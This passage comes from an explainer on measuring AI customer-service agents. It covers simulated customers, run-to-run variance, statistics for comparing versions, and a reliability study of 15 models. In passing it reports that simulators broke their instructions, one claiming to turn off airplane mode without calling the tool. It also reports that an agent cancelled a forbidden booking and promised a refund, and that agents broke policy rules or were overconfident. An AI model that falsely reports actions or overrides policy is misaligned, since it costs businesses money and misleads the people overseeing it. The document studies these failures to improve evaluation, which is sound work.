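Prompting the simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator to be less polite, it matched speakers of African American Vernacular English better but speakers of Standard American English worse. Giving it a name and a home city improved the match for India but worsened it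 for Kenya.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer uses a simulated phone, which limits what the customer can report. This probably explains much of the fall in customer errors from 40% or more to 16%. Barres and colleagues didn't add such tools to the shop or airline tasks. The experiments with people didn't include telecom, so they can't show whether simulated customers that make fewer errors also give a more accurate pass rate.

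UserProxyBench checks whether a simulator follows its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 2,141 criteria for 375 tasks from the τ family. For example, a simulator must not reveal a phone number before the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 applied them. A simulator's fidelity score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion.

Jain and Sandhu found that GPT-5.5's average success rate as the agent ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which of seven simulators it talked to. On the shop tasks alone, the range was 59% to 89%. In 24.4% of the successful trials, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions. One simulator claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never called the tool. Simulators abandoned or changed their goal less often than they spoke too soon, but doing so lowered the agent's pass rate by about 52 points.

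A simulator can follow its instructions without resembling a person. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest fidelity score of the simulators, but the agent also succeeded most often with it, so a simulator that follows instructions well may still be an easy customer. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator, and only one person checked a sample of the criteria and judgments. In telecom, where a program could check the customer's actions, simulators skipped a required action in 54 conversations, and 23 of those conversations still met every criterion.

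*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), a system that learns from real conversations. CUE turns a conversation into a list of numbers representing the person's style and behaviour, then translates those numbers into written directions for a simulator. It can also generate new lists to simulate new customers. The researchers compared the results with 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. The table shows the absolute difference between that rate and the agent's success rate with new customers generated by CUE.

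| Model playing the customer | Without CUE | With CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points |

CUE helped one model, made almost no difference to another and made the third worse. A simulated customer can also sound human without matching the human success rate. With Gemini as the customer, a rival method scored highest on one test of natural behaviour but missed that rate by 34 points. Kantharuban and Mueller didn't test whether CUE ranks different agents in the right order.

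Phan and colleagues trained small models to play customers, using human conversations and people's notes on why they wrote each message. They also taught the models 13 realistic habits, such as changing a requirement midway or not answering a question. The agent's success rate with each purpose-built simulator they tested was within 10.3 points of its rate with human customers, closer than with any general-purpose model. But this result comes from one agent and two invented businesses, and the earlier question about which GPT model produced the results applies here too.

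### What a simulated score can support

In Jain and Sandhu's tests, simulating the customer cost between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation. A team can run hundreds of these conversations after every change to a prompt, at any hour, with the same instructions each time. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take a person 35 to 40 minutes. At $15 an hour, wages would be a little over $2 per conversation, before recruitment fees and staff time. That is too expensive for daily testing, but 500 conversations before a release would cost about $1,200 in wages.

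Comparing two agents is a more promising use of a simulator than predicting how either will do with real customers. If the simulator raises both agents' scores by 14 points, the difference between them is unchanged. But it may help one more than the other, since an agent that is unusually good at asking for missing details gains little from a customer who volunteers them. The experiments with people each used a single agent, so they provide no direct evidence that simulators rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each business to check whether the ranking stays the same.

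A drop in the simulated score is good evidence that a new version of an agent is worse, provided that the simulator, its prompt and the tasks haven't changed and the drop is larger than chance would produce. A low score can also justify holding an agent back. If someone reads the failed trials, sets aside those the simulated customer caused, and still finds many mistakes by the agent, real customers are unlikely to fare much better. A high score is weaker evidence that an agent is ready for release, because it shows only that the agent can serve this simulator. Replacing the simulator can move the score by 15 points or more, so the manager should write its name and version next to the threshold.

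Before claiming that an agent will serve a given share of customers correctly, a company needs to test it in conversations with people, including people from the groups it serves. The agent's success rate differed by 11 points between speakers of the two American dialects, which a test with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed. The manager also can't subtract 14 points from every simulated score, because that gap was measured with GPT-5.2 and one particular simulator. To correct the threshold, the manager needs to run the airline's own agent on the same tasks with both simulated and human customers.

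## Why the same agent scores differently each time

Replacing the simulated customer can change an agent's pass rate by 15 points or more. But even with the same tasks, prompt and simulated customer, two runs of the same agent usually produce different pass rates.

### 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. There is no simulated customer to add to the variation. The study paired three models with two scaffolds and ran each pair at two temperatures. It repeated each of these 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 trials in total.

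Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who got the worst run first, changed the prompt, and then got the best run would report a 5-point improvement even if the new prompt had no effect. The standard deviation of the ten scores, roughly the typical distance between one run and the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

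The ten runs differed even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next token. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six set-ups, and it was not lower than at the model's usual temperature in any of them. Temperature 0 also reduced the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% with the other. A company that tests at temperature 0 and deploys at temperature 1 may therefore be testing an agent that performs differently from the one its customers get.

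These standard deviations are small partly because the benchmark has many tasks. If it had only 50, like the airline benchmark, and they were just as unstable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 4.7.

### How small differences grow

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. In an agent, the difference soon changes a tool call, the tool returns a different result, and the two runs continue from different information.

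Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and passed.

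Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed this divergence: with one scaffold, the median position of the first difference for DeepSWE-preview moved from token 5 to token 56. An early divergence doesn't by itself explain a failure, because runs that end with the same result also diverge early. It matters on tasks that the agent could either pass or fail.

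Airline conversations can also diverge because the simulated customer may answer a differently worded question differently. OpenRouter's airline leaderboard describes two trials in which GPT-4o mini handled the same request. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, but the rules forbid it because she bought the ticket more than 24 hours ago without insurance. In one trial, the agent cited the 24-hour rule and refused. In the other, it cancelled the booking and promised her a $208 refund. A manager who saw only the first trial would have concluded that the agent follows this rule.

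### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the numbers can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting the two large numbers first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects a model on a shared server. The server processes simultaneous requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the rounding depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model outputs.

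To show the effect, Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. A business that runs its own server can choose to accept slower responses to make them repeatable, but one that buys access to a model usually can't control the server's code.

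Removing the randomness wouldn't make the score a better estimate, either. At temperature 0 on a deterministic system, an agent might always pass a task it would otherwise have a 60% chance of passing, and always fail one where its chance would be 40%. In Miller's example, the tasks' pass chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into a certain pass and every other chance into a certain failure. The variance between tasks then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated trials can't reduce this part of the variance, so Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

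### Six sources of variation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, trace inconsistent results to every part of a test, from ambiguous task descriptions to the scoring method. For an agent that talks with customers, the main sources are these:

| Source | What can differ | Do more trials average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | another 50 tasks might be easier or harder | no, only more tasks do |
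| Model sampling | the agent's words and tool calls | yes |
| Simulated user | the customer's words, and which model writes them | yes for the words, no for the choice of model |
| Serving provider | the software and settings that run the model | only if the trials use several providers |
| Tools and environment | timeouts, rate limits, crashes | yes for isolated faults, but not for one that affects every run |
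| Grader | the verdict on a given conversation | yes for a model judge's wavering, no for a wrong answer key |

The rules for handling technical faults can affect a score as much as the faults themselves. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any trial that reached 120 seconds and counted it as a failure, whereas τ-bench's software left some broken trials out of the average, which is how a small model scored 93.3%. OpenRouter gives zero to any trial that reaches 200 steps, and its simulated customer sometimes keeps a stuck agent talking until then.

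Graders that use a language model also add some variation, but it may be minor. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated its whole test five times with one agent. About 60% of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent's final work passed formal verification, and the rest from the other parts of the score. Of 32 combinations of scenario and persona, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16.

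### Differences between runs and providers

OpenRouter sells access to models that many other companies host, and it runs the airline tasks repeatedly to decide where to send its customers' requests. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ, and it also has an unusually large collection of repeated runs. According to its *Auto Exacto* documentation page, the runs use temperature 0 and by default attempt each task once.

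The leaderboard snapshot of 3 December 2026 gives a standard deviation between runs for 71 of its 141 entries. The median is 2.3 points, and 59 of the 71 values lie between 1 and 4. The top 39 entries score between 75.0% and 80.0%, so another round of runs could easily change their order.

Two entries near the bottom have standard deviations of 14.4 and 13.3 points. Model sampling is very unlikely to explain this, because even an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of only 7.1 points. Something must have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a fault at a provider. A company can guard against this by spreading its runs over several days, so that a single fault is less likely to skew them all.

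The same model can score differently depending on which provider hosts it. A model requests a tool by writing text in a special format, which the provider's software, called a parser, converts into a call. A bug in the parser can keep a correct request from reaching the tool. After OpenRouter began sending requests to better-performing providers, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the airline tasks rose from 69% to 74%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 53% to 55%, according to the company's blog post *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026). Oliva calls the DeepSeek result statistically significant but doesn't say how many runs it comes from. With one run before and one after, a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

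Oliva found that *quantization* (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) had no measurable effect on tool calls by itself. Many people blame it for these differences, but Oliva more often blames the parsers. The differences tend to be largest just after a model's release, before the software fully supports its format. The programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't sell a routing service, also considers tool calling particularly vulnerable, because models learn specific conventions that a provider can implement incorrectly.

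OpenRouter pins each test run to one provider, and it moves a provider down its list if that provider's score falls more than two standard deviations below the model's baseline. A company testing an agent can also pin the provider, and should choose the one that will serve its customers.

### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and the agent tries each of them K times. Task i has a true pass chance pᵢ, the share of trials the agent would pass if it repeated the task forever. Two quantities then determine how noisy the mean pass rate is:

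B = the variance of pᵢ across tasks

W = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over tasks

B is large if the agent almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others. W is large if it has a middling chance of passing many tasks.

On one task, the pass rate over K trials misses pᵢ by random noise with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, which averages W/K over all tasks. Drawing the task at random adds B. One task's observed pass rate therefore has a variance of B + W/K, and taking the mean of T independent tasks divides this by T:

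variance of the mean pass rate = B/T + W/(TK)

The first term is the variation that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and running more trials doesn't change it. The second is the variation between reruns of the same tasks.

For pass-or-fail results, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. W is p minus the average of pᵢ², and B is that average minus p², so the average cancels in the sum. With one trial per task, the formula therefore reduces to the familiar p(1 − p)/T.

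A common mistake is to estimate the variance of a success rate p by dividing p(1 − p) by the total number of trials, as if each trial were a new task. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but the mistaken calculation gave 2.5. Mustahsan and colleagues include the mistaken formula in their recommendations, although they give the correct one later in the paper.

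### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

It is 1 if results differ between tasks but each task gives the same result every time, and 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, so that all the variation is luck.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation on GAIA and FRAMES, two benchmarks without simulated customers, running 64 trials per question. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, and the team used 50 of its questions. On GAIA, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models.

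GPT-5 attempted 50 FRAMES questions 64 times each and answered correctly in 77.3% of the 3,200 trials. The 95% confidence interval still ran from 69% to 86% because there were only 50 questions. Wrongly treating all 3,200 trials as independent would have given an interval of about 76% to 79%.

The correlation depends on B as well as W, so a higher correlation doesn't always mean a more consistent agent. On GAIA's hardest level, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and the paper concludes that GPT-5 was more consistent. But the paper's figures imply that W was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more. GPT-4o had a lower correlation because it got only 6.6% of the answers right, which left little difference between questions and so a small B. The paper also advises trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation rises too.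 That would be a bad rule for releasing an agent, because an excellent agent that passes every task 95% of the time has a correlation of 0.

The correlation is more useful for deciding how often to repeat each task. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks. The model passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six never. This implies a correlation of about 0.93, so further trials on those tasks would add almost no information. The mid-range model in *AgentLens* had mixed results on half of the cases, so repeating them would be worthwhile.

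A company can estimate both parts from its own results if it runs each task at least twice. For a task with c passes in K trials, the estimated variance within the task is

(c/K) × (1 − c/K) × K/(K − 1)

and averaging this over the tasks gives W. To get B, one takes the variance of the tasks' observed pass rates and subtracts W/K, the part that is only noise. Without this subtraction, the correlation comes out too high when there are few trials. This is probably why GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.428 after 2 trials and 0.304 after 64.

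### More trials or more tasks

For example, an agent with an 80% pass rate on 50 tasks and an intraclass correlation of 0.6 has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so B is 0.096 and W is 0.064. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

| Tasks × trials | Total trials | Standard error for new tasks | Noise between reruns of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
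| 50 × 2 | 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 50 × 8 | 400 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 200 × 2 | 400 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Running each of these 50 tasks eight times instead of once makes the score vary much less between reruns, but it hardly improves the estimate for new tasks. The standard error of that estimate can't fall below 4.4 points, even with unlimited trials of the same 50 tasks. Running 400 different tasks once each takes the same number of trials and lowers the standard error to 2.0 points. To predict how an agent will handle untested requests, a company should therefore use as many different tasks as it can and repeat each one only a few times.

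In practice, a new task usually costs more than another trial. GPT-5.1 costs an average of $0.39 per airline task on OpenRouter's leaderboard, so 400 trials would cost about $156. Writing 350 more tasks and checking their answer keys would take people weeks. If a task costs a certain amount to write and each trial costs a certain amount to run, the most precise estimate for the money comes from about

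K = √((cost of a task / cost of a trial) × (W/B))

trials per task. With $50 per task, $0.50 per trial and the values of B and W above, that is about 8. If a program can generate tasks for $1 each, it is 1 or 2.

The variance formula also assumes the tasks are independent, but the telecom tasks in τ²-bench are not. For such tasks, Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for related results within a group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44).

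### Comparing two versions

Suppose the airline's manager wants to know whether a new prompt has improved the agent. Both versions can run on the same 50 tasks, and the manager can subtract the old pass rate from the new one task by task. Statisticians call this a *paired comparison*. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears in the subtraction. The variance of the average difference is

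D/T + (W_old + W_new)/(TK)

where D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the two versions. If the new prompt raised every pass chance by the same amount, D would be zero, and it wouldn't matter which tasks the manager had picked.

Real changes help some tasks more than others. The next table gives the standard error of the difference, in points, assuming that the two versions' true pass chances have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. Both versions use the values of B and W from the example.

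| Comparison | 1 trial per task | 8 trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version, conclusion about new tasks | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Same tasks, paired, conclusion about new tasks | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Same tasks, paired, conclusion about these 50 tasks only | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Pairing removes most of the variation between tasks. The remaining noise comes mainly from the trials, so repeating them then helps a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing or repeated answers. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

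In Milletarì and Kundu's example with business agents, a Qwen model scored 53.4% on 104 travel-booking tasks before extra training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The paper reports a standard error of only 1.1 points for the 9.3-point difference, so the gain is clearer than the two scores' overlapping confidence intervals suggest. That error matches the noise expected between reruns with 20 trials per task, so it shows that the model improved on these 104 tasks. The gain is less certain for other travel tasks, because the observed pass rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24.

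If each version has run only once, the manager can use *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the tasks where the versions disagree. Say the new version passes 10 tasks that the old one fails, and the old one passes 4 that the new one fails. The test statistic is

(|10 − 4| − 1)² / (10 + 4) ≈ 1.8

and it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The new version's pass rate is 12 points higher, but this could still be luck.

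To plan the number of runs in advance, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula:

runs of each version = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the test should detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size Δ. At the coding study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each version, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. In the airline example, σ is 3.6 points, so the manager needs 9 runs of each version to detect a 5-point difference and 51 to detect a 2-point difference.

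The manager should calculate σ from the results on each task, as √(W/T), rather than from the spread of a few overall scores. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, using the results for each question made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

These run counts apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. Wang objects to error bars that come only from rerunning the same questions, because they leave out the variation from the choice of questions. In the paired example, the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of 2.0 points. Even with unlimited trials, 50 tasks would give the manager an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on new requests only if it was at least 5.5 points. Detecting a smaller improvement with the same reliability would take more tasks.

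## A reliability profile of 15 models

Even a precise pass rate doesn't show whether the airline's agent fails on the same requests every time, whether a customer's typos affect its performance, whether it can tell when it has made a mistake, or how much damage its mistakes do. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 clean airline tasks to measure these four properties separately, calling them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took them from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance.

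### The tests

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides the 26 airline tasks, each agent attempted the 165 questions of GAIA, which call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then changed the conditions in three ways:

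- *Rewording.* GPT-4o rewrote each task's instructions five times, keeping the meaning but adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- *Faults.* Each tool call had a 20% chance of running into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- *Formats.* The tools returned the same data in a different form. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the field that held it got a new name.

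After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it had succeeded. GPT-4o checked the record of each trial for broken rules.

### Consistency

If an agent passes a task in a share p of its trials, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the study averages this over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, so failing one time in ten costs more than a third of the score.

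Five trials make an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. On average, the formula gives 0.71 for a task with a true pass rate of 90%, and 0.20 for one with a true pass rate of 50%. An earlier version of the formula had a larger error. It gave zero to every task on which the five trials disagreed, so four passes out of five counted the same as a coin toss. After four readers pointed this out, the formula was changed, and four out of five now scores 0.36. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which version produced them.

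An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent on that task. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page that combines results from both benchmarks, the agent with the lowest pass rate (16.7%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80). A release threshold for consistency therefore makes sense only alongside one for the pass rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent takes the same actions in each trial, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether its costs stay similar. Agents tended to repeat the same kinds of action in a different order. The order matters to an auditor who has to reconstruct what happened, but a customer won't notice which record the agent looked up first.

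### Robustness

Each robustness score is the pass rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal pass rate, capped at 1. An agent whose pass rate falls from 80% to 72% when customers make typos scores 0.9.

The fault test makes 20% of calls fail, but the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls because the testing software first retries each failed call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. An agent that makes ten calls per trial would see no errors in about four out of five trials. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a booking system that is down for an hour.

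### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent succeeds; for example, the agent should pass about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Confidence *discriminates* if it is higher on the tasks the agent passed than on those it failed. The study measures discrimination as the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, and guessing would give 0.5.

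Suppose two agents each pass seven tasks out of ten:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each of its 7 successes | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence on each of its 3 failures | 70% | 92% |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Discrimination score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify the three customers it failed. Agent B is very overconfident, yet a business could find all its failures by checking every case where its confidence is below 94%. Sending doubtful cases to a person depends on scores that separate failures from successes, as Agent B's do.

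The *Brier score* combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) across the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability. Agent A scores higher on it in this example, so a manager who plans to use confidence to pick cases for review should look at the discrimination score instead.

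### Results for the airline tasks and for GAIA

Over 24 months of model releases, pass rates climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. The two benchmarks differ in the details:

| | Airline tasks | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | small to moderate gains | almost no gain; GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no better than their predecessors |
| Consistency | generally higher | lower, with large swings in cost |
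| Calibration | severe overconfidence in all agents, slightly less in newer Claude models | much better, with clear gains in recent models |
| Discrimination | close to chance for most; modest for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | modest for most, but stagnant or worse over time |
| Rewording | little effect on most leading models | large drops for several models |
| Faults and formats | scores close to 1 | high scores |

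Rabanser and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the airline's small set of tools. Only a few tool calls could carry out a cancellation, however the customer phrases it. An agent that misreads a GAIA question, by contrast, may search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds. The simulated customer's wording also varies between ordinary airline trials, so rewording may add less variation there than in GAIA, where the question is fixed.

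Newer models are still sensitive to rewording. In the combined results, robustness to rewording ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and more capable agents don't reliably score higher. For an airline, the overconfidence is probably the more serious finding. If an agent reports high confidence after nearly every conversation, staff can't use its confidence to find the refunds it got wrong.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

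### Violations and their severity

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked for violations such as revealing another customer's data, cancelling something the customer hadn't asked to cancel, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, and bending the rules under pressure. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, accepting a booking reference in place of the required identity check counts even when the user is the real passenger, because someone who guessed the reference would also gain access.

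Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Across both benchmarks, the share of trials with a violation ranged from 1% for the best agent to 33% for the worst. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

The study gives each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and uses the worst one in each trial. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of trials with a violation) × (average severity in those trials)

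Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average, which covers only consistency, predictability and robustness. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 on each of those three and does something catastrophic in 1% of its conversations, which would mean ten catastrophes a day at an airline with 1,000 daily conversations. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, so including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.85 to about 0.89.

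They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, a limit the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. Even a limit on the safety score can hide serious violations, because the worst violation weighs only four times as much as the mildest. Few airlines would consider one large unauthorised refund only as bad as four trivial slips. Separate limits for each type of violation, with the strictest for the most harmful, would avoid this.

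### Stricter requirements when nobody checks

The study also recommends higher reliability where the agent's output takes effect without review. A wrong refund proposal wastes some of the clerk's time if a clerk approves every refund, but it loses money if the agent issues the refund itself. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

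Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this. He bought a full-fare ticket to a funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration tests would have exposed the problem, though they didn't run any on that chatbot.

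In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the team recommend that an agent meet thresholds on all four dimensions before it leaves testing. They want higher consistency and safety from a chatbot that handles money than from an internal research assistant. They also recommend providing a way to undo an agent's actions, and repeating the tests at regular intervals because an update to a model can change its reliability without changing its pass rate.

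The more mistakes human reviewers catch, the more their review lowers the requirement. Of 100 wrong refunds, 10 go through if clerks catch nine in ten, and all 100 go through if clerks approve whatever the agent proposes. The Princeton researchers say that hardly anyone has measured how well people and agents work together over many steps, so the airline would have to measure how many mistakes its own clerks catch.

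### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with the same pass rate below 100% can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time, but they say this applies only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching.

In *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that in unsupervised, high-stakes work, the pattern of failures stops mattering only when the success rate reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 1,000 conversations a day, that range runs from one failure a day to one every 100 days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, although a straight line through the trend would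 reach perfect reliability in about three years.

The tracker's scores partly support the objection. Across the 15 agents, the pass rate and the overall reliability score correlate at about 0.92. Much of this correlation comes from the Brier score. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a Brier score equal to its pass rate, so an overconfident agent looks more predictable simply by succeeding more often. The pass rate correlates much less with outcome consistency (about 0.4) and robustness to rewording (about 0.1). Agents with similar pass rates can also differ in safety. Three agents have pass rates between 79% and 80%, but they broke rules in 1%, 3% and 6% of their trials.

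### Are the weights arbitrary?

The overall score gives consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects that the study offers no principled way to choose other weights, although a bank and a research assistant need very different ones. The reviewer also asks whether some of the twelve metrics measure the same thing, which would count it twice.

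The Princeton team admits that the choices are subjective. It fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments so that its expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the selection. It advises users to look at the individual metrics and to reweight or drop those that don't suit their purpose. A brainstorming tool, for instance, shouldn't give the same answer every time.

The weights affect the ranking. The agent in first place on the tracker leads on predictability. The second-place agent would rank first on consistency alone, and the seventh-place agent, which passes only half its tasks, would rank first on robustness alone. An agent that does nothing would get full marks for outcome consistency and robustness on any benchmark with free passes, because it passes the same tasks under all conditions.

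For release decisions, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the metrics separate instead of weighting them, and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. An agent then can't make up for a poor record on refunds with steady costs, and nobody can lower a minimum after seeing the results.

### Can a model judge the violations?

The PREreview reviewer points out that the safety scores depend on GPT-4o as the judge, and its reliability is unknown. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to have people validate the judgments. Until then, some of the improvement in safety is uncertain. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and judged agents released up to two years later, so it may have missed subtler violations by the newer ones.

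An airline can avoid the problem for the most common type of violation by using a program instead of a judge to compare each refund with what the customer paid and what the policy allows. Rules about what the agent says are harder to turn into code, so for those somebody should read a sample of the trials the judge passed as well as the ones it flagged.

### Are 26 tasks enough?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of what agents do, but they don't answer this objection directly. They do compare the 26 clean tasks with the full 50, and almost every agent scores better on safety and predictability without the faulty tasks. That supports using the clean tasks, but 26 is still a small number of tasks.

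Each airline task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the pass rate. For an agent that normally passes about 75%, losing a single task lowers a robustness score from 1.00 to 0.95, so small differences between agents mean little. Rare violations are even harder to detect. The five normal runs give 130 airline trials per agent, and an agent that breaks a serious rule in 1% of conversations would have at least a 27% chance of completing all 130 without a violation.

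The broad pattern is better supported than the scores of individual agents, because it rests on 15 models and, for most findings, 165 GAIA questions. But the study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one could change the profile. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact system in use. That evidence is no longer valid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

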